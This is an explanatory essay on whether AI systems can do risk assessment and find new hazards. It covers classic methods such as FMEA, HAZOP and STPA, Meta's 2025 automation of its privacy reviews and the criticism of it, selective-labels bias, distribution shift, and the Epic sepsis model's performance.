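# Can AI systems perform risk assessments? Repeating past assessments and finding new or unintended risks

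## What does a risk assessment do, and what makes a risk new?

Risk assessment means working out what harm an activity, product or system could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be, so that somebody can decide whether to go ahead and with which precautions. Engineers developed many of its formal methods for chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Banks, software companies and makers of household goods now do their own kinds of risk assessment. Teams of specialists have usually done this work, but companies have begun to give parts of it to AI systems. Whether a system that learned from old assessments can do more than repeat them depends on which part of the assessment is meant and on what counts as a new risk.

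### Three questions and a decision

A risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be (Kaplan and Garrick, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, 1981). Each set of answers forms a triplet of a scenario (s), its probability (p) and its damage (x), and the risk is the set of all triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives an example in which a fire or explosion has a likelihood of 0.01% and would cost $100,000, injure two people and damage the firm's reputation. The 1981 paper rejects the common shorthand of risk as probability times consequence, because multiplying them can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent minor harm.

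The same paper distinguishes a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the chance that the danger turns into harm. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. Awareness is also a safeguard, so a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who does not.

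Later standards keep this structure. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*). *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (Collier, Gruss and Abrahams) describes three steps for consumer products. Hazard identification means finding potential sources of harm. Risk estimation means judging how likely and how severe each identified harm is. Risk evaluation means deciding whether the estimated risk is acceptable. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) finds nearly the same division in ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, which calls the middle step "analysis".

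A qualitative risk assessment, as Paté-Cornell (2025) notes, may conclude only that a risk is "small" or bigger than another, while a quantitative assessment computes the probability and consequences of each failure scenario.

Evaluation is a different task because it needs facts that are not in the hazard list. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation. A rational person, they say, takes on a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and refuses it if the same benefits are available with less risk. Touzet and colleagues likewise leave the level of tolerable risk to policymakers. So even if a system correctly identified and estimated every hazard of a product, that would not settle whether a company should sell it. Identification matters most for new risks, because a hazard left off the list gets no probability, no severity score and, except by luck, no safeguard.

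### Three methods on one dehumidifier

A home dehumidifier draws damp air over a cold coil, collects the water in a tank and blows drier air out through a vent. Suppose a manufacturer adds a feature that lets the owner start the machine from a phone. Kaplan recommends that an assessor begin by writing down the "as-planned" scenario, in which everything goes right. Here, the machine stands clear of walls and fabric, starts on the owner's command, and stops when the tank is full. The assessor can then look for departures from the plan using three standard methods, each with a different starting point.

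Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the parts. For each part, the analyst lists the ways it can fail to do what it should, called failure modes, and their causes and effects. The analyst scores severity, occurrence and detection, typically from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. By the usual convention, a high detection score means that the fault is hard to catch in time. The following example row is for the dehumidifier, with invented scores.

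| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan motor seizes | Heat builds up and the plastic housing catches fire | 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 × 3 × 6 = 162 |

If the factory starts testing every motor before shipping, the detection score might fall to 2 and the priority number to 54. A leaking tank with scores of 4, 6 and 3 would then rank higher, at 72, even though the leak only wets the carpet. The priority number helps a team decide what to look at first, but it has the weakness that Kaplan and Garrick saw in multiplication.

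A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) begins with deviations from how a process should run. Rausand (2005) describes it as a qualitative technique, first developed for chemical plants and later extended to software. A team from several disciplines works through a set of guide words over a series of meetings. In a University of Idaho textbook's version, the team selects a component, notes what its designers intended, and combines a parameter such as flow with a guide word such as "more", "less", "none" or "reverse". For every deviation, the team looks for causes and consequences and asks whether the existing protections are adequate. For the dehumidifier, combining "less" with "airflow" leads the team to consider a clogged filter, a chair against the vent, or a wet towel on top of it. Combining "other than" with "start command" might lead them to consider a child with the owner's phone. The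 guide words make the search more orderly, but the hazards come from what the team members know and can imagine. The sessions also take up much of experienced people's time, and even a thorough one cannot guarantee that the team has considered every possibility.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with control. As Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set it out, the analyst first names the losses that the people concerned want to avoid, then the states of the whole system that could lead to them, and then draws a diagram of who or what commands what. In this case the owner commands the phone app, the app commands the machine's controller, and the controller commands the fan and the compressor. The analyst next asks how each command could be unsafe, and the handbook gives four ways:

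- Nobody gives the command when it is needed: the controller does not cut the power as the housing heats up.
- Somebody gives the command in the wrong circumstances: the app starts the machine while laundry covers the vent.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order: a start signal waits for a lost connection and arrives hours later, when the owner has forgotten it.
- The command lasts too long or stops too soon: the machine runs all weekend in an empty house.

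The laundry case shows why the starting point matters. The phone, the app and the compressor all do what their designers specified, so an analyst who checks each part for failures could easily miss the risk. Leveson and Thomas collect real accidents of this kind. In one, a rental-car company in Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferry's motion therefore disabled all the company's cars on board, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks had cleared the decks.

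The handbook also claims that, in many comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older methods found, plus others. That claim needs independent support, because Leveson developed the method and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the details. The accidents are enough to support the narrower point that harm can occur when no part has failed.

### Recorded, recombined and unrecorded hazards

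A risk can be new in at least two ways, which call for different abilities. It helps to grade hazards by how much of them has already been recorded.

A recorded hazard is one whose type already appears in past assessments or incident records. Overheating, for example, is a recorded hazard of dehumidifiers. Collier and colleagues cite a US recall of about 1.5 million units that could overheat and catch fire. An assessor who knows the recall database should list overheating as a hazard for any new dehumidifier model.

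A recombined hazard is an unrecorded combination of parts that are each already on record. Blocked vents, overheating and remote switches are all familiar. Before the phone feature, the person who pressed the button stood next to the machine and could see the shirts drying on it. Remote start removes that safeguard, which probably no one had ever listed. The cars on the ferry are another example, since immobilisers and ferries had both existed for years.

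An unrecorded hazard has a mechanism, or a kind of harm, that appears in no record available to the assessor. The standard example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which chemists introduced as refrigerants around 1930. Several refrigerants then in use were poisonous or flammable, so assessors judged CFCs on toxicity and flammability, and were broadly right to call them safe on both counts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light. An assessor in 1930 could have scored toxicity and flammability perfectly and still missed this harm, because ozone loss was not among the hazards being assessed.

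These grades depend on the record used and on the date. Kaplan and Garrick make a similar point about risk in general, using the example of a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox held a rattlesnake that other people had put there. He would have said that reaching in was safe, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. The hazard from CFCs was unrecorded in 1930. By the early 1970s, scientists had measured CFCs in the open air and had begun to work out how small amounts of a reactive substance can destroy a great deal of ozone. The hazard was by then much closer to a recombined one, and Molina and Rowland reached it largely by joining findings that other people had already published. A claim that a person or system has found a new hazard is therefore incomplete until it specifies whether the hazard is new to the company's own files, to the industry's, or to the whole of published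 science.

An unintended risk is not necessarily new, because "unintended" refers to what the designers aimed at and "new" refers to what the record contains. Product-safety practice has long included foreseeable misuse, which Collier and colleagues describe as use that the manufacturer did not intend but could have expected, for instance because a user misreads the instructions. Drying clothes on top of a dehumidifier is unintended, but any manufacturer that reads its complaints will have it on file. The damage from CFCs was both unintended and unrecorded, and assessments missed it because it was unrecorded. An AI system that lists many unintended uses of a product has not yet shown that it can find new hazards, because it may have drawn all of those uses from old complaints.

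### Four kinds of AI system

People who argue about whether "AI" can assess risk often have different systems in mind, and the systems differ in what they return.

A classifier sorts cases into categories, and it can only use the ones its developers gave it. They train it on past cases, such as thousands of product descriptions, each with the grade a reviewer gave it. For the phone-controlled dehumidifier, it returns a grade such as "low" or "medium". This is a form of risk estimation, but it isn't based on a list of hazards.

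A novelty detector scores how much a case differs from the training data. The new dehumidifier might score high because few earlier models had a radio link. That would be a reason to have a person review it, but the score doesn't indicate that the problem involves laundry or heat. A harmless difference, such as an unusual shape, could raise the score just as much.

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate text. It can write the analysis itself, as FMEA rows, HAZOP deviations or unsafe commands. Collier and colleagues gave ChatGPT 3.5 this task for six products, including a dehumidifier, and found it generally better at brainstorming than at giving expert guidance. An LLM has learned from far more than old risk assessments. Laundry, phones and house fires all appear in ordinary writing, so it has probably learned about the elements that make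 up a recombined hazard.

An agent is a model, now usually an LLM, that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. With access to a test bench, an agent could run a dehumidifier with a towel over the vent and read the temperature inside. The temperature sensor and its alarm limit would serve as a checker, which is a test, simulator or rule that shows whether a proposed failure really occurs. Because the agent takes a new measurement, it could find a failure that isn't in any record. But it can confirm only the failures that its checker can detect. For example, a thermometer inside a 1950s refrigerator could not have detected the coolant's effect on ozone.

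### Scoring a list that nobody can complete

Researchers who test such systems commonly score the output against a reference list of hazards drawn up by experts. Recall is the share of the real hazards that the system finds. Precision is the share of the hazards it reports that are real. Suppose the experts list 20 hazards for the dehumidifier and an LLM reports 30, of which 12 match. Its recall is 12/20, or 60%, and its precision is 12/30, or 40%.

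Both figures are calculated as if the experts' list were complete and correct. Some of the 18 unmatched items may be nonsense, but any real hazard that the system found and the experts overlooked is also among them, and is scored as an error. If the experts go back and accept three of the 18, their list grows to 23. The system's precision rises to 15/30, or 50%, and its recall rises to 15/23, or about 65%, while the recall of the experts' original list is 20/23, or about 87%. Comparing a system's output with a reference list can therefore measure how well it finds hazards that experts already know, but somebody has to examine the mismatches one by one before the system can be credited with a hazard they don't know.

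The experts also can't fix this by checking that their list is complete, because they would need a full set of hazards to compare it with, and they don't have one. Critics raised this objection against the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants. They argued that the possible scenarios are endless, that any list is finite, and that the worry is about the scenarios nobody has thought of. In a later talk, Garrick still called incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. STPA has the same problem. Leveson and Thomas state that their four types of unsafe command are provably complete, but the analyst must still supply the circumstances in which a command becomes unsafe, and no proof covers those.

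Kaplan and Garrick grant that the critics have a point and give two replies. First, every alternative, including doing nothing, also has an incomplete list, so incompleteness alone is not a reason to reject one of them. Second, an analyst can add a category, "other", for everything not yet thought of, and estimate its frequency from the evidence that nothing in it has happened so far. If such events occur at a steady average rate of φ per machine-year, the chance of seeing none in T machine-years is e^(−φT), which falls to about 5% when φT reaches 3. A million machine-years without an unlisted accident therefore make a rate above three per million hard to believe. The method is weakest for the newest products because they have the least operating history. For a feature with a thousand machine-years of use, it excludes only rates above about three per thousand, and three per thousand would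 be an alarming rate for house fires.

The calculation above also assumes that people would have noticed any harm. CFCs were in use for more than forty years before Molina and Rowland published, and the calculation would have counted each of those years as evidence that the "other" category was nearly empty.

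## Why do critics say that AI can only repeat past assessments?

The claim that AI can only repeat old risk assessments reached a wide public in 2025, through a dispute about Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On 31 May, the American broadcaster NPR published *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), which used internal company documents to report that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, staff reviewers had done almost all of this work. They checked whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or help spread false and toxic content, and had to approve it before Meta could release it to billions of users.

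### What Meta automated

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire. In most cases it receives what a company slide called an "instant decision", which identifies areas of risk and the requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects by hand, such as those that involve new risks, but no longer by default. The product team decides whether a project gets this review.

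Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used "human expertise" for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audits the system's decisions on projects that no person assesses. However, Allyn and Bond found that Meta was considering automated review for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both accounts could be true, because a trivial change to a teenager's account page is a low-risk decision in a sensitive area, but much then depends on who decides that the change is trivial.

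Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview summarised in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the system behind them applies rules that people write in advance, such as rules for deleting data. Anything the automation does not address goes to a person.

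Meta reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*, and has built hundreds of reusable requirements into the review system. For new products that these requirements may not cover, such as certain AI features, senior experts make the critical decisions. Their decisions then become requirements for later products.

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reported that Michel Protti, who runs product compliance and privacy, said technology could now handle routine processes. In March 2026, Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, described a system that pre-fills documents and scans product proposals and code for problems.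 He wrote that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts double-check it. That is more human involvement than NPR had described, although he also wrote that manual processes should be the fallback. Protti says the programme finds risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently, but his post gives no count of risks found or missed, so readers cannot test the claim.

### The legal duties behind the reviews

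The law requires Meta to carry out many of these reviews. In the United States, the requirement comes from a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, which had accused Meta of breaking an earlier privacy order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) obliges Meta to run a privacy programme with a documented risk assessment. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause*, Meta must conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it. An FTC fact sheet adds that Meta must share the written reviews with an outside assessor, its chief executive and, on request, the FTC. An automated review therefore has to leave a record that an outsider can read.

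The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act requires platforms to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from illegal content and of the risks to children. A week after the NPR report, the Molly Rose Foundation and 23 other organisations and individuals asked Ofcom, the regulator, to announce that an assessment produced wholly or mostly by automation would not normally meet this standard (*Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act*, 2025). Ofcom did not go that far. *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments if humans are in charge* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports that Ofcom officials said on 19 June that platforms may use AI to help complete the assessments as long as humans remain accountable. That condition does not specify how much of an assessment AI may write. In September the Molly Rose Foundation (2025) asked Ofcom to investigate whether Meta was meeting its duties,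 arguing that a sufficient assessment would have identified risks that Meta was by then rushing to address.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of their services. Allyn and Bond reported that Meta had announced internally that decisions about EU products and user data would stay with its headquarters in Ireland. The European Commission has since faulted Meta's assessments twice, both times in preliminary findings that Meta can still contest. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) describes Meta's assessment of risks to children under 13 as "incomplete and arbitrary" and calls on the company to change its method. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), published in July, covers features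 such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

These findings are not evidence against AI reviewers. The Commission opened its proceedings in May 2024, a year before the NPR report, and does not attribute the gaps to automation in its announcements. The risks to young children were also not new. The Commission complains that Meta seems to have disregarded readily available scientific evidence, including evidence that roughly 10–12% of children under 13 use Instagram or Facebook. In the previous section's terms, this was a recorded hazard, and an assessor who only repeated the published record would have listed it.

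### The replication argument, premise by premise

The most explicit version of the criticism came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, spend most of their article on Meta's record, and their case against AI as an assessor takes up a few sentences. It can be set out as follows:

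1. An AI model can only replicate patterns that it learned in training.
2. In risk assessment, those patterns are the ways in which people conducted earlier assessments.
3. A major goal of risk assessment is to identify new or unintended risks.
4. Therefore AI cannot identify such risks, and is ill-suited to risk assessment.

The article's conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that repeating the patterns of earlier assessments cannot reveal a new or unintended risk. This is false for unintended risks, because past assessments record many uses that designers did not intend. In one of EPIC's own examples, Facebook let advertisers choose racial groups when they targeted housing advertisements. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji reasonably say that the company should have assessed the discriminatory effect first, but housing discrimination is a very well-documented harm, and a checklist compiled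 from past cases could have caught it. The argument therefore has to rest on new risks.

**The first premise is that a model only replicates patterns.** Whether this is a serious limit depends on what "pattern" means. A system trained on a thousand old privacy reviews might learn only that the word "location" tends to appear near the words "ask for consent". It would then fill in the form for a new product with phrases from old forms, which is what EPIC fears. But it might instead learn a general rule about causes, for example that people reveal more than they mean to when they misjudge who can see what they write. A system could have learned that rule years ago from reviews of photo albums and status updates.

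Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji describe how Meta's AI app showed people's chatbot questions on a public feed. Many users who had asked about a skin rash or a court case did not know that strangers could read their questions. The hazard was a new combination of chatbots, public feeds and confused users, all of which were already familiar. A system that applied an old rule to the new feed would have found it by replicating a pattern.

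EPIC could answer that even if a model can learn such a rule in principle, any given model may not have learned it. The usual wording and the underlying cause mostly occur together in old reviews, so a system that has learned only the wording can look competent until it has to assess an unfamiliar product. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also stress that an assessor has to understand who will use a product and which social norms apply. Unlike a rule about heat, a rule about what people wish to keep private may not hold in another country. And if the questionnaire doesn't cover whether a feed is public, the system lacks the fact it needs to apply its rule. These are good reasons to test a system before relying on it, and later sections report such tests. But these objections do not establish that replicating past assessments rules out finding new risks. That premise is strongest for unrecorded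 hazards such as ozone loss from CFCs, where no assessment yet contained the general rules that would have exposed the danger.

**The second premise is that the patterns come from earlier assessments.** This is true of a classifier trained on one firm's files, but not of an LLM, which is trained on far more text than Meta's reviewers wrote. Neither Sherman nor Protti says what Meta's system learned from. If Sherman's description is accurate, part of the system may have learned nothing from old reviews, because it applies rules that people wrote. In that case, the system repeats past judgments by design. Meta describes "automating the identification of known risks and mitigations".

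The best defense of EPIC's position is that a company can make a broad model narrow again. If Meta gives an LLM the company's past reviews as examples and has it choose from a fixed set of requirements, the rest of the model's training may have little effect on the result. The output would omit any hazard that has no matching requirement, even if the model could have described that hazard in response to an open question.

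**The third premise is that a major goal is to find new or unintended risks.** Few risk assessors would deny this, but it is not the only goal. Most of 1,800 reviews a month probably concern modest changes, where the main task is to apply every known safeguard. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that automation could cut duplicated effort there if humans kept a check on it. An EPIC supporter can reply that modest changes also cause surprises, since a small adjustment to a recommendation algorithm reaches billions of people. Reviewers used to debate the unforeseen effects of such updates.

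Critics conclude that AI cannot find new hazards, which is a much stronger claim than that it finds them unreliably. If an AI system found a single new hazard, the first claim would be false, but the second could still be true. The weaker claim is also more useful because it leads to a comparison with the human reviewers the system replaces, who also miss things. A former Meta employee told Allyn and Bond that public scrutiny after a launch "regularly finds issues the company should have taken more seriously", and nearly all of those launches had gone through human review.

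EPIC's practical recommendation does not depend on the stronger word, though. A company that removes a safeguard ought to show that the replacement works, and the public has little reason to trust a system if nobody has published its miss rate. In this form, the objection is about missing evidence for a particular system, not about what AI can do in general.

### Somebody has to recognise the new case

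In replying to its critics, Meta concedes much of the argument that AI can only repeat past assessments. If automation handles the known cases and people handle the novel ones, it matters less whether the automation can find anything new. But this division of labour works only if novel cases can be identified before a person has studied them. Together, Meta and NPR describe two ways to do this.

In the process Allyn and Bond described, the product team decides whether to ask for a manual review. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not primarily evaluate them on privacy. It evaluates them partly on how quickly they launch products. Even a conscientious team would have to notice an unfamiliar risk by itself, and Meta used to employ specialists because product teams often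 miss such risks.

Sherman described routing by coverage, in which a case goes to a person if the written rules do not address some part of it. This should work for obviously new kinds of product, but it is much weaker for recombined hazards, because each part already has a rule. The phone-controlled dehumidifier has a radio link and a heating hazard, each covered by its own rule, so every box on the form gets an answer and the case is not sent to a person. Routing by coverage would also have failed for CFCs, because no unanswered question on the form would have pointed to the ozone layer.

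Suppose 1,800 projects arrive in a month, 20 of them carry a new hazard, and the routing step sends 12 of those 20 to experts. Suppose also that the experts find the hazard in 90% of the new cases they see, and that the automated system finds none on its own. The share of new hazards found is the routing rate times the experts' rate, 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Perfect experts would raise it only to 0.6, because the other eight projects never reach them.

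Audits can find some of the rest, but only slowly. If 90% of the projects, or 1,620, receive an instant decision and auditors re-examine a random 5% of them, they will draw on average 0.4 of the eight missed cases a month, or about one every two and a half months. They will still have to recognise it. Auditors would find more by sampling the riskiest projects more heavily, but to do that they need some idea of where the unfamiliar risks lie.

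Two features of Meta's process reduce the problem. First, expert decisions become requirements, so a hazard that a person finds once is recorded for every later product, and the automated part can go beyond its first rules. This helps only with hazards that reached an expert or came to light after launch. Second, Protti describes an expert double-check. If an expert actually examines every project, new cases don't depend on routing alone to reach an expert. But Protti does not say how long these checks take, and "double checking for accuracy" may mean confirming what the AI wrote rather than looking for what it left out. A company could also have a model flag unfamiliar cases, if models can recognize them.

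### Learning what the company will accept

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also make an argument that does not depend on novelty. They write that Meta has a long record of releasing risky products. A model trained on that record would learn which products the company approved and apply the same threshold to new ones. Their example is chatbots that held sexual conversations with children. If the training data show that Meta launched them, the model will "learn" that Meta can launch similar products.

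The replication argument is about identifying hazards, but this objection is about evaluating risks, so getting better at finding hazards would not answer this objection. A system could correctly list every hazard of a new chatbot and still approve it because the company had approved similar chatbots.

This criticism assumes that the model learns from past launch decisions and that nobody has corrected them in hindsight. A company could instead label its old projects by what happened afterwards, using complaints, injuries and lawsuits, and a model trained on those labels might be stricter than the reviewers were. Written rules like those Sherman describes don't involve training on past launches, but the people who write them work for the same company and choose how strict to be.

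Human reviewers also apply their company's threshold for acceptable risk. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji report that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved an internal policy that let chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They argue that leadership sets such policies and must answer for them, whether people or AI systems do the review. They add that employees can push back or become whistleblowers, and that automation removes some of the people who might. For this reason, they want regulators to require risk assessments and companies to publish them, so that outsiders can see which risks a company has decided to accept. Publication would expose a lax threshold whether it came from a manager or a model. How closely a model follows its company's threshold, though, depends on which answers its training examples label as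 correct.

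## What does a model trained on past decisions learn to repeat?

The argument that AI can only repeat past assessments is strongest against a classifier that a company has trained on its own old reviews. The developers give it n past pairs of a case, x, and a label, y. The case might be the answers on a product's review form, and the label is the output they want for it. Training adjusts the model f to make its average error over those pairs as small as possible:

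minimise (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss, ℓ, is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the label. The formula has no term for safety, so what the model learns about safety depends on what the labels record.

A model trained to predict reviewers' decisions minimizes its loss by matching them, so it reproduces the reviewers' knowledge and blind spots, along with the level of risk the company was willing to accept, which was EPIC's complaint. A model trained to predict recorded harms, such as fires within two years of launch, can disagree with the reviewers and be right, for instance about a type of battery they had always passed.

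### A perfect score on 1,000 reviews

Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 past reviews and approved the product in 950 of them. Thirty of the approved products later caused a harm that no question on the review form covered, such as a fire after someone started the machine by phone. The table compares three possible models on those reviews.

| Model | Agreement with past decisions | Recall for the new harm |
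|---|---|---|
| Copies every past decision | 1,000/1,000 = 100% | 0/30 = 0% |
| Approves everything | 950/1,000 = 95% | 0/30 = 0% |
| Copies the 50 rejections and also rejects the 30 harmful products | 970/1,000 = 97% | 30/30 = 100% |

A company choosing a model by its agreement with past decisions would pick the one that misses every fire. More training on the same labels would not help, because each rejection of a harmful product would count as a mistake.

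The company could instead label the 950 launched products by whether they turned out to be harmful, but the model's only input would still be the form. If no answer on the form distinguishes the 30 harmful products, the model can do no better than give all 950 the average risk of 30/950, about 3.2%. But suppose the form asks, for an unrelated reason, whether the product connects to a phone. If 200 of the launched products do, including 24 of the 30 harmful ones, the model would learn a risk of 24/200, or 12%, for connected products and 6/750, or 0.8%, for the rest. This would be a useful warning that the reviewers never gave, but a person would still have to work out what the hazard is.

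### Nobody sees the harm that a rejected product would have caused

The other 50 products never went on sale, so nobody knows what harm they would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring them, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists cases from medical testing, child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation.

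If the developers enter "no harm" for the 50 rejected products, the data will show a harm rate of zero for them and 3.2% for the approved ones. The model may then learn that the features that alarmed the reviewers are signs of safety. Leaving the 50 out avoids that error but leaves the model with no evidence about products like them.

A standard correction gives more weight to the rare launched examples of a risky type. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that such corrections often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. The problem is clearest when reviewers rejected every product with a particular feature, because then there are no launched examples to give more weight to.

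Differences between reviewers can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one loan officer might approve an applicant whom another would reject. If cases are assigned to officers roughly at random, the lenient officers' files show what happened to applicants whom the strict officers would have rejected.

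Experts' agreement can also substitute for a missing outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines human decisions with observed outcomes, using a child-maltreatment hotline as its real-world case. In its simulations, the combined labels gave the best results except in one failure mode. But experts can agree on a mistake, as the manufacturer's reviewers did when they agreed to approve all 30 of the harmful products.

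A model trained on the outcomes of past investigations can have different biases from the people who chose the cases. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city trained a model called Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients to predict which applications contained serious errors. The training data had no labels for recipients who had never been investigated. Yet the first version was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality, whereas caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The developers reweighted the training data to even out the errors between nationalities, but some biases remained in a live pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system.

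### Three kinds of distribution shift

Even a model trained on good labels learns from one set of cases and is then applied to another. A difference between the two sets is called a distribution shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds, using p for probabilities in the training data and q for probabilities in the data the model is applied to.

**Covariate shift** occurs when the distribution of inputs differs between training (p) and use (q), but the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same (q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y|x) = p(y|x)). For example, a dehumidifier maker that used to sell large machines for basements starts selling mostly small ones for bedrooms. A small machine is as likely to overheat as before, but the training data contain few small machines, so the model's estimates for them are poor. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021),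 a textbook, gives the example of a model that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons.

**Prior probability shift** is a change in how common each outcome is, q(y) ≠ p(y), while the inputs seen with each outcome keep the same distribution, q(x|y) = p(x|y). Suppose the maker uses a model to sort complaints, and 80% of complaints about dangerous machines mention a burning smell, compared with 10% of complaints about harmless ones. If 2% of complaints concern dangerous machines, a complaint that mentions the smell has a 14% chance of being about a dangerous machine (0.8 × 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98)). Then a bad batch of motors raises the share of complaints that concern dangerous machines to 10%. People mention the smell at the same rates as before, but a complaint that mentions it now has a 47% chance of being about a dangerous machine. If the model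 still returns 14%, it will leave urgent complaints in the queue.

**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes while the distribution of inputs stays the same (q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x), while q(x) = p(x)). For years, a "yes" to "Does the product have a radio link?" meant that the machine could report a full tank to its owner's phone. After a redesign, the same "yes" means that the owner can start the machine from another town, so the risk is different even though the forms look the same as last year's.

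*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift, a change in how inputs relate to labels, the hardest kind of dataset shift for any model that learns from examples, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes of this kind. Theory supports this part of the replication argument best. But whether a change counts as concept shift depends on what the labels record. After the 1974 work on CFCs, a model trained to predict reviewers' decisions would have faced concept shift, because the same refrigerant now deserved a different verdict. A model trained to predict the harm itself would not have, because the refrigerant was already harmful and had only been mislabeled.

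Shift and selective labels can occur together, as when a company enters a new market with records only of the products it chose to launch in the old one. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) presents a method for estimating, before deployment, how a model will perform under both problems. In tests on intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that corrected for only one. The method assumes that the observed features explain which cases got labels, and this assumption can fail when the form omits a harm.

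### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals offer better field evidence than product-safety teams because they learn within days what happened to most patients. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. The model raised alerts on 18% of patients and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis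 cases, or 67%.

In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to Epic's labels. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said the model had in effect learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He did not call Epic's figures wrong, because Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore reflects different labels as well as a different hospital.

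*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how much the model depended on what clinicians had already done. It calculated the results three times for 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time discarding more of the late scores.

| Scores that counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
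| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those that also came before clinicians ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

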